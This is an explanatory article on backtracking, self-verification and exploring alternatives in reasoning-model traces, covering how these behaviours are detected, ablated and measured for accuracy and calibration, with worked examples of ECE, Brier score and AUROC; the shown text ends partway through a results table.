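# Backtracking, self-checking and exploring alternatives in reasoning models, and what happens to accuracy and calibration when they are removed

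## What are slow-thinking behaviours, and what does reliability mean here?

A reasoning model is a large language model given extra training to write an extended chain of thought before its final answer. The text before that answer is its trace, which may be a few lines long for an easy sum and can be as long as a book chapter for a hard competition problem. Much of a long trace consists of steps that a textbook solution would leave out, such as working out a result a second time, abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point, or trying another method to see whether the answers agree. Researchers call these steps slow thinking, and one way to find out what they contribute is to remove them and measure what changes.

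### Reasoning models and their traces

Ordinary language models can show their working too, and since 2022 users have got better answers by prompting them with phrases such as "Let's think step by step". But these models mostly work straight through to an answer without going back, and reasoning models do far better on hard problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the gap in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% without voting.

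DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, and that a model that never backtracks cannot fix a bad start. This is plausible, but comparing R1 with GPT-4o cannot establish it, because they differ in their base models, training data and much else, and R1's traces are more than ten times as long. Showing that backtracking itself makes the difference requires removing it while changing as little else as possible.

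Studying these behaviours requires a model whose trace researchers can read and alter. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but hid its traces. R1 followed in January 2025 with public weights and readable traces. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that open-weight models give researchers the complete trace, whereas a commercial service may summarise or hide part of it. The paper also warns that even a complete trace may not reflect the computation inside the model. A sentence such as "let me check that" is therefore evidence of a check, and fairly good evidence if correct arithmetic follows, but it doesn't prove that one took place.

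Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, labelled 400 of R1's traces and found that they follow a regular structure. R1 restates the problem, then makes a long first pass that breaks it into parts and reaches an interim answer. Shorter cycles follow in which it reconsiders its work, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively", until it settles on a final answer. A candidate answer is one that the model states inside the trace before it finishes, and reflection is the part of the trace after the first candidate answer. The length of the restatement hardly varies from task to task, and most of the difference in trace length comes from the reconsidering.

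Two of their examples show how mixed the results can be. One asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as much white. R1 reaches the right answer, three, on its first pass, then repeatedly goes over the meaning of "half that much" without adding anything new. The other asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. R1's first answer, 720, is correct, but it then gets 240 by a second method and 480 by a later one, and the trace goes back and forth between them for about twenty cycles. The same researchers found that Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasons much as R1 does, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

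### RL-trained and distilled models

Models pick up these habits in two main ways, and the difference matters because many experiments use only one kind of model.

An RL-trained model learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The cleanest case is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, and nothing in the reward depended on how the reasoning went. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

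$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. The update makes the tokens of that attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Since this applies to the whole attempt, habits that appear more often in successful attempts tend to become more common. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and its use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum attempt length at step 8,200, so the extra room may explain part of the spike.

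Distilled models learn by imitating another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reproduce about 800,000 samples token by token, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. But the distilled models learned to write "wait" by copying it from those traces, and their distillation training never rewarded them for what the word led to.

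Some evidence suggests that the training method affects how well a model recovers from errors and how often it backtracks. *BODHI* (2026) inserted a spurious step into a partly completed mathematical trace and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. RL-trained versions of four models recovered better than their distilled counterparts, by 4% to 7% for three of them and by 29% for Qwen2.5-32B. In the quantum field theory study, further training a small reasoning model with reinforcement learning left the average at about 24 backtracks per trace but cut it on failed attempts from 31.4 to 27.7. Training on worked examples lowered the overall average to 14.4.

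The two kinds are less distinct than their names suggest. R1 itself was trained by imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek filtered the imitation data and corrected some of it by hand. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-sounding habits may owe a good deal to that curation.

### The three behaviours

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, describe slow thinking by its non-linear shape. In linear reasoning each step builds on the one before and the model never returns to a step once it has written it. Three kinds of move break the line:

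- Self-verification is checking a result or step that the model has already produced.
- Backtracking is rejecting an earlier step or approach and returning to a point before it.
- Exploring alternatives is considering another answer, case or method, whether or not the first has failed.

A small puzzle can illustrate all of these behaviours. The task is to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 with ordinary arithmetic to reach 32, and we assume that every number must be used exactly once. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) includes this puzzle and uses others like it to study how models learn these behaviours. The trace below is invented, and a real one would be longer and less orderly.

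| Trace | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. | Linear step, giving the first candidate answer |
| Let me check that I used everything. No, the 30 is left over. | Self-verification |
| So that doesn't work. Back to the four numbers. | Backtracking |
| I could build 32 as 35 − 3 or as 8 × 4. An 8 looks easier to get from 25, 30 and 3. | Exploring alternatives |
| 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8, so (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. | Linear steps, giving a new candidate answer |
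| Check: 5 + 3 is 8, 8 × 4 is 32, and each number appears once. | Self-verification |

A purely linear trace could have gone straight to the correct answer, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, or stopped at the wrong one, 25 + 3 + 4. The trace in the table avoids the wrong answer because the model checks its first attempt against the rule that attempt broke. If the model had only added 25, 3 and 4 again, the check would have confirmed a wrong answer, yet the number of self-verifications counted would have been the same.

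The same model can reason in either style. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that the first word of the trace can determine which one it uses. Distilled R1 models checked and revisited their steps when made to start with "Okay", but tended to go straight through when made to start with "To".

Papers define these behaviours differently. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count only the checking step as verification and a change of course after a failed check as backtracking, as the table does. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts a step as backtracking when the model recognises a flaw and changes direction, and puts comparisons between two workable routes in a separate category. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts trying a new approach after a failure as backtracking, so the search for an 8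 in the puzzle would also qualify. Nguyen and colleagues define "backtracking thinking" even more broadly, to include checks and alternatives as well as returns. Raw counts of "backtracking" are therefore not comparable across these papers.

### Accuracy and calibration

A model can be unreliable because its answers are wrong or because nobody can tell which of them are wrong. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, measures only the first problem. For the second, researchers ask the model for its verbalised confidence, the probability of being right that it states in words or numbers. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, had models choose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about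 eighty of them should be correct.

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Yoon and colleagues compared the reasoning model GLM-Z1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4, on a set of factual questions called NonambigQA. GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence was a better indicator of whether its answers were correct on all three of the usual measures.

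The first of those measures is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with more weight for fuller bins. With $N$ answers, of which $n_b$ fall in bin $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

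$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) asks instead whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, put money on the right one having the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $c^+$ for the confidence in a random right answer and $c^-$ for that in a random wrong one, and with ties counting as half a win,

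$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.25. Each right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum is 2.725, so the Brier score is 2.725/10 = 0.2725. All 21 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

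Model B's confidence is 0.95 on six answers, all of them right, and 0.55 on the other four, one of which is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin (0.95 against 1.00) and 0.30 in the lower one (0.55 against 0.25), so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15. The squared errors are 0.0025 for each of the six answers at 0.95, 0.2025 for the right answer at 0.55 and 0.3025 for each of the three wrong ones. They add up to 1.125, which gives a Brier score of 0.1125. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of these pairs and the other three are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 19.5/21, or about 0.93.

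A third case helps to show what each number misses. Model C also gets seven right, and states 0.70 every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| B: 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.1125 | 0.93 |
| C: always 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

Model C has a perfect ECE, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so it can't help someone choose which answers to double-check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this case as their reason for reporting AUROC beside ECE in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect miscalibration. If Model B's 0.95s became 1 and its 0.55s became 0.25, its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score to 0.075, but its AUROC would not change. *Calibration as a First-Class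 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That holds for someone deciding whether to act on a single answer, but choosing which tenth of a model's answers to check by hand requires the ranking.

Model A is fairly realistic. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on mathematics questions and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. This lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC, so the model moved partway from A towards C but no closer to B.

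A change in accuracy can also change these scores, even when the model expresses confidence exactly as before. If an intervention makes Model A get two more answers wrong while it still states 0.95, its ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The Brier score has the same problem, since even a model that always states its exact chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p(1-p)$ per answer, which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran several of their tests on factual questions, where longer reasoning makes little difference to accuracy and a change in calibration is easier to interpret.

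### Ways of removing a behaviour

An ablation removes or suppresses one component of a system to see what changes. For slow-thinking behaviours, researchers have five main ways of doing it:

- They can block the words that usually introduce the behaviour, such as "wait" or "alternatively", while the model is writing.
- They can edit the finished trace to take the behaviour out and have the model answer again from what is left, as Yoon and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 as the editor.
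- They can cut the trace short and take whatever answer the model gives at that point.
- They can steer the model, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to make the behaviour rarer.
- They can change the training data so that the model sees more or less of the behaviour before it ever attempts the task, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

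These methods test different things, as the number puzzle shows. Deleting the failed attempt at 25 + 3 + 4 leaves the correct expression, which the model found because of that failure. The edit can show how much the model's answer and confidence depend on the text in front of it, but not whether the model needed the failed attempt to find the expression. Blocking "let me check" acts before the model corrects itself and might leave it stuck with 25 + 3 + 4, unless it checks in other words or in none. Steering does not depend on particular words, but it may also change behaviours other than the one under study. Cutting the reasoning after the first line removes the check, the return and the new calculation together, so any loss could come from the missing arithmetic or the missing backtracking. Changing the training data produces a different model, which may have learned to manage without the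 behaviour.

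## How are these behaviours identified in a trace?

All of these ablations need a rule for recognising the behaviour, either to find the text to remove or to confirm that the behaviour has become rarer. Some rules just count the word "wait", while others require access to the model's activations. Different rules can give quite different counts for the same trace.

### Counting marker words

The easiest method is to search the trace for phrases that usually introduce a behaviour. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace into steps at line breaks and searches them using a typical list of phrases. A step counts as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait", "hold on", "make sure" or "let me check", and as backtracking if it contains one such as "alternatively" or "another approach". The paper defines reflection as any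 re-examination of earlier steps, including checks that come before the first candidate answer.

Matching this list against the number puzzle from the previous section gives one reflection and no backtracking. "Let me check that I used everything" counts as a reflection, but "Check: 5 + 3 is 8" doesn't because the list includes "let me check" and not "check" alone. The line where the model gives up on its first attempt ("So that doesn't work. Back to the four numbers") contains none of the backtracking phrases.

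A longer list would catch more, but the right list depends on the model. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on traces that R1 and gpt-oss-120b had written for the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. The words that the smaller models found hardest to predict were mostly at turns in the reasoning. For R1 these included "perhaps", "another" and "probably", and for gpt-oss "check", "evaluate", "actually" and "wait". Because the lists reflect how hard words are to predict rather than how often each model uses them, "wait" may be missing from R1's list only because it is easy to predict there. Still, comparing two models with a single word list risks measuring their vocabulary rather than their behaviour. DeepSeek's count of ten reflective words during R1-Zero's training has a milder version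 of this problem, since a model's wording can change during training even if it checks its work no more often.

To test their list, Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with those of three language models. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. That sounds reassuring, but most steps in a long trace are ordinary calculation, so two labellers can agree often by calling nearly everything "other". Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

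$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that 80% of steps are "other", 10% are reflection and 10% are backtracking. Two labellers who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of steps. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.56.

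### Asking a language model to label steps or traces

A language model judge can recognise a check that contains no stock phrase. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 one step at a time, with definitions of reflection and backtracking and an instruction to choose "others" when in doubt. By those definitions, both checks in the puzzle count as reflection, and the line where the model gives up on its first attempt counts as backtracking. The line where it weighs 35 − 3 against 8 × 4 probably falls under "others", because the prompt has no label for exploring alternatives when the model has retracted nothing. The judge sees only the text of that one step, so it cannot tell whether "5 + 3 = 8" is new or an unmarked repeat of something twenty lines earlier.

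Labelling the whole trace at once avoids that problem but doesn't show how often each behaviour occurs. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked each of nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. Two of them come close to slow-thinking behaviours. Self-correction means revising an earlier step or claim, and hypothesis testing means considering alternatives, cases or interpretations. Both would be marked present in the puzzle, and also in R1's trace about the round table, which went back and forth some twenty times. A check that only confirms a result fits neither definition, so the check in the puzzle's last line would not be recorded.

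The researchers measured how far GPT-4o agreed with three other judges on 600 mathematics traces. For self-correction, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the judge, so a finding about it could change with the choice of judge. For hypothesis testing, kappa was fairly low with all three judges (0.51 to 0.59), which suggests a vague definition more than one bad judge. Averaged over all the behaviours, raw agreement was 84% to 89% but kappa was only 0.46 to 0.56, so the gap in the invented example above is realistic. A manual check of 120 traces gave a much higher kappa of 0.90 for six behaviours, but this is probably too high if the checkers could see GPT-4o's label before deciding.

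GPT-4o could also see the correct answer when it labelled a trace, so it may have read the same hesitant sentence less charitably when the trace's answer was wrong. This would most affect the label "confidence calibration", which GPT-4o assigned when the certainty expressed in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning. Unlike ECE, this label doesn't compare stated probabilities with outcomes. Among the text-only models, 99.6% of traces with the label had correct answers, compared with 20.0% of those without it. Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the label tracks sound reasoning and not just correct answers, because it appeared on only 3.4% of these models' lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so this is weak support.

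### Locating candidate answers

Experiments that cut or block reflection first have to find where it starts, which means finding the first candidate answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this in its larger annotation scheme. A passage counts as a candidate answer, or "Conclusion", if the model asserts it as a possible final answer. It usually ends an attempt at the problem, and a check often follows. An answer that holds only under an assumption ("if it were 4, ...") does not count. In the automatic version, a language model first gives every passage some other label, then picks out the Conclusions in a second pass, because a single pass sometimes found none.

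A single labelling error can greatly change how much of a trace counts as reflection. The puzzle's first line, "25 + 3 + 4 = 32", is a bare calculation, so an annotator could easily label it as an ordinary reasoning step. The first candidate answer would then be the fifth line, and the reflection would shrink from five lines to one. Lee and colleagues found that their automatic annotator often mislabelled Conclusions as reasoning.

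Candidate answers also reveal little about the checks a model makes along the way. Lee and colleagues distinguish global verification, in which the model reviews a whole solution after reaching an answer, from local verification, in which it questions an intermediate step and settles it within the next few steps. They counted 6.1 global and 19.1 local verifications per trace, so a method that only compares successive candidate answers would miss about three quarters of the checks.

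### Drawing the trace as a graph

ReasoningFlow records how the parts of a trace relate to one another. It cuts the trace into short passages, usually a sentence or a clause each, and makes every passage a node. Labelled edges run from earlier nodes to later ones, so the result is a directed graph without loops. The user's question is a separate Context node. The model's own text can have eight node types:

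| Node type | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sets out what comes next |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier nodes |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier node |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false |
| Example | Illustrates a general idea |
| Reflection | Gives an opinion or feeling about earlier nodes |
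| Conclusion | Asserts a candidate or final answer |

The 14 edge types fall into four groups:

| Group | Edge types |
|---|---|
| How a step follows from earlier ones | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
| What a plan is for | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| What an opinion expresses | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Whether two claims agree | support, attack |

Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for edges. These scores are high for such a detailed scheme, but the annotators had designed it themselves. The two annotators of each trace also worked from the same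 division into nodes, so the scores don't measure disagreement about where one step ends and the next begins.

The labels in the larger dataset are less certain. Google's Gemini models annotated 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics. Lee and colleagues tested the annotators on the hand-labelled traces using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The best scores were 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for edges, and most of the information about checking and backtracking is in the edges. The stronger model repeatedly failed on 289 traces, so the team used a weaker one for the edges as well. The edge score was higher, at 0.869, on 30 traces where a person corrected the automatic labels instead of labelling from scratch, though the researchers acknowledge that this is a more lenient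 test.

These annotation errors affect rare categories most. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator for R1's competition mathematics traces, the share of errors that fed into no answer hardly changed (89.3% against 89.7%), but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The automatic annotation also cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace, whereas counting words costs almost nothing.

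As a graph, the puzzle's six lines become about eleven nodes. Each check produces a "verify" edge, from the answer to the plan to check it. "So that doesn't work" is a Reflection node with a "negative" edge from the first answer. But on a strict reading there is no "backtrack" edge, because that label joins one stated plan to another and the trace never announced 25 + 3 + 4 as a plan. The methods therefore disagree even about a trace this short:

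| Method | Checks | Backtracking or correction | Exploring alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions from the previous section | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marker words | 1 | 0 | No category |
| Single-step labels | 2 | 1 | No category |
| Whole-trace labels | No category | Present | Present |
| Graph | 2 | 0 | No category |

A graph describes how a reader would connect the sentences, but the model's computation may connect them differently. Lee and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B with Thought Anchors, a method that hides an earlier step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. Its scores predicted ReasoningFlow's edges no better than linking each step to the ones just before it. This may be partly a weakness of Thought Anchors, whose scores become noisy when steps are far apart. Even so, an edge from an answer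 to its check is not evidence that the check depended on that answer.

### Fixed categories and open ones

All the schemes so far use categories that researchers chose in advance. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, argue that this biases the analysis towards the researchers' own theories and misses behaviours nobody thought to list. In their method, a language model compares two models' traces for the same question, describes how they differ, and looks for those features in other traces. A simple classifier then uses the features to predict which model wrote each trace. Whenever the classifier is wrong, the language model proposes more features.

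Across 12 open models, the resulting categories identified a trace's source model with 80% to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, family or specialism. In comparisons of Qwen3 models of different sizes, they outperformed the categories of Gandhi and colleagues by 11.7% on average, though the two often did about equally well on one mathematics benchmark. They also included habits missing from that fixed list, such as writing out a molecule's structure to "visualise" it. However, the procedure looks only for differences, so backtracking may not appear among the categories if two models do it equally often and in the same way.

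The choice of scheme can affect whether models seem alike. Lee and colleagues compared how often each node-edge-node combination occurs, and found that R1 and QwQ were far more similar to each other than the ordinary models they were built from were. They concluded that reasoning models in general, including gpt-oss, have similar structures. Li and colleagues labelled each step by behaviour on mathematics problems and found that R1 and gpt-oss differed sharply. R1 often branched into new ideas, while gpt-oss followed longer chains of deduction. Both findings can be true, because the first comparison averages over three kinds of task and many sorts of step, which could hide a difference in branching.

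### Hard cases

Some passages are hard to classify with any method, such as the common case of "wait" followed by a restatement. A word search would count "Wait, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4" as reflection, though it only repeats the question. Under ReasoningFlow's guide, a passage is a Reflection if it expresses an opinion about earlier work and the trace would still be logically complete without it. "Wait, no" is therefore a Reflection, while "wait" followed by a fact gets the label the fact would have had on its own. This rule is sensible, but a judge needs the earlier text to apply it, and Zhang and colleagues' single-step prompt doesn't include any.

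Elimination of options is harder to classify. On a multiple-choice question, a model may reject A, then B, and settle on C. This is exploring alternatives, but calling each rejection backtracking seems wrong if the plan was always to check every option. ReasoningFlow labels such cases as Assumption nodes joined by "proceed" edges. Lee and colleagues found 2,514 patterns of this kind, along with 161 proofs by contradiction, in which the model assumes something in order to refute it. They are not entirely consistent, because they count chains of assumptions as a form of backtracking when they compare their scheme with work in cognitive science. A study that uses multiple-choice questions could report far more or less backtracking depending on whether it counts these rejections.

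A contradiction that the model never notices can be missed or mistaken for a self-correction. Suppose a trace concludes that the answer is Wednesday and later, without comment, that it is Tuesday. The trace contains no marker word to count, and a judge that reads one step at a time can't see the conflict. ReasoningFlow records an "attack" edge between the two answers, but it uses the same edge when a model openly corrects itself. Counting self-corrections therefore also requires a sign that the model recognised the conflict, such as a "negative" judgement or a plan to check. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding the best explanation of some evidence, has a judge score backtracking and unresolved contradictions separately.

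### Finding directions in activations

To get from the written text to the computation behind it, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that goes with a behaviour. The standard recipe takes the average activations at steps that show the behaviour and subtracts the average at steps that don't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one step, and the bars mark separate averages over the steps with and without the behaviour. The accuracy of the resulting direction depends on the labels. If half the "reflection" steps are restatements that begin with "wait", the direction will partly represent that word.

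Zhang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder without labels. This small network learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a dictionary, which here had 2,048 entries. The activations came from the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as it worked through 500 mathematics problems. Because the training doesn't show what each direction represents, the researchers then used GPT-5's step labels to find which directions were most active during reflection and which during backtracking. The two sets overlapped considerably, though both were easier to tell apart from everything else than from each other. This small model may have no sharp internal boundary between checking its work and changing course.

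The main test of such a direction is to intervene on it, and weakening the reflection direction did reduce the number of reflection steps. However, those steps are also counted using labels for written text, so a direction that only made the model avoid phrases like "let me check" might pass the test too. Nyandwi and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers to predict GPT-4o's labels from the activations of Qwen3-4B. The classifiers did better than chance for several behaviours, which suggests that those labels correspond to something inside the model.

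### Commercial models hide their traces

None of these methods works properly on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the raw traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return no thinking text by default. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers using GPT-5.5 can get an optional summary and the exact number of reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini returns only the final output unless the developer switches on summaries of the raw thoughts. The exception among these companies' reasoning models is gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain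 of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return its full reasoning and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

Counting "wait" in a summary measures the habits of the model that wrote the summary. A judge can label a summary, but the summary is likely to omit checks that only confirmed a result, and it may reduce twenty rounds of going back and forth to one sentence. The first candidate answer may be missing or out of place, and activations are not available. Researchers cannot edit the thinking either. Anthropic requires developers to send it back unchanged when a conversation continues, and its system ignores any text they insert where the thinking was omitted.

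The evidence from full traces comes from open-weight models, which in these studies range from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to R1 with 671 billion. Outsiders can still measure a commercial model's accuracy and verbalised confidence, and can often adjust how much it thinks overall, but they cannot remove one behaviour and leave the rest.

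## How often does reflection correct a wrong answer?

Researchers can study reflection without removing it by comparing the answers a model proposes as it reasons. If the first answer is wrong and the final one is right, something in between must have corrected it. These comparisons show that most reflection leaves the first answer unchanged. However, they cover only reflection after the first answer, and models do much of their checking before it.

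### From the first answer to the last

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, listed the lines in each trace that stated an answer or came within a trivial step of one, such as taking the last three digits of a number. A separate program marked each answer right or wrong.

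The researchers count the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer changes to a right one. The remaining reflections replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and usually fewer than 2% were corrective.

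These percentages understate how useful reflection was. Most first answers were already right, so there was nothing to correct. And a model that corrects its answer once and then restates it five times adds one corrective and five confirmatory reflections to the count. A fairer measure is how many wrong first answers were corrected by the end of the trace, minus the right answers that reflection changed to wrong ones. The last column below gives this net figure, calculated from the paper's averages over the five benchmarks.

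| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Reflection tokens per trace | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2,240 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | RL | 79.3% | 82.4% | 1,005 | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | RL | 82.0% | 85.0% | 6,477 | 17% |
| R1-0528 | RL | 89.1% | 90.6% | 3,114 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 61.5% | 64.4% | 894 | 8% |
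| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 62.3% | 65.1% | 1,259 | 7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 79.8% | 81.4% | 2,633 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3,305 | 19% |

Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models that reflected at greater length did not reliably gain more. Mistral's Magistral-Small wrote over six times as many reflection tokens as gpt-oss-20b, but its accuracy rose by about the same amount. Three of the four models that the paper classes as distilled removed a smaller share of their errors than any RL-trained model did, which would fit the idea that they copied the habit of reflecting without learning to use it. But the fourth, Qwen3-8B, removed a larger share than any other model.

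The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. On AIME 2024, reflection changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 points. On OlympiadBench, it added 3.4 to 8.6 points. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, it raised Qwen3-8B from 92.2% to 97.4%, removing two thirds of the model's errors. The overall counts of confirmatory and corrective reflections overrepresent unfavourable cases, because the researchers ran each AIME problem 32 times and the two AIME sets supply 56% of the traces. But some of the gain on OlympiadBench may come from first answers that were incomplete rather than wrong. If a problem asks for every solution, a model may state the first one it finds and add the others later.

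Six of the eight models proposed more answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024, and Kang and colleagues conclude that models do not match their reflection to the difficulty of the task. This is true of the number of answers but not of the amount of text. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, but its reflections used over 50% more tokens on AIME.

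All of these figures depend on correctly identifying the first answer in each trace. Four annotators checked 426 of the extractions and judged about 94% of them correct. But they looked only at answers the extractor had found, so their check doesn't measure how many it missed. If it missed a wrong answer early in a trace, a real correction would look like a correct first answer.

### Stopping at the first answer

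If reflection mostly confirms the first answer, a model should be able to stop early with little loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with two small classifiers. An answer detector checked each sentence for a candidate answer as the model wrote it. A question classifier predicted from the problem alone whether reflection was likely to correct anything. Thinking stopped at the first candidate answer if the question classifier predicted no correction, and at the third if it predicted one. They also tried the detector alone, stopping every trace at the first candidate answer.

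| Benchmark | Full trace | Always stop at first answer | Stop at first or third | Tokens saved by first-or-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
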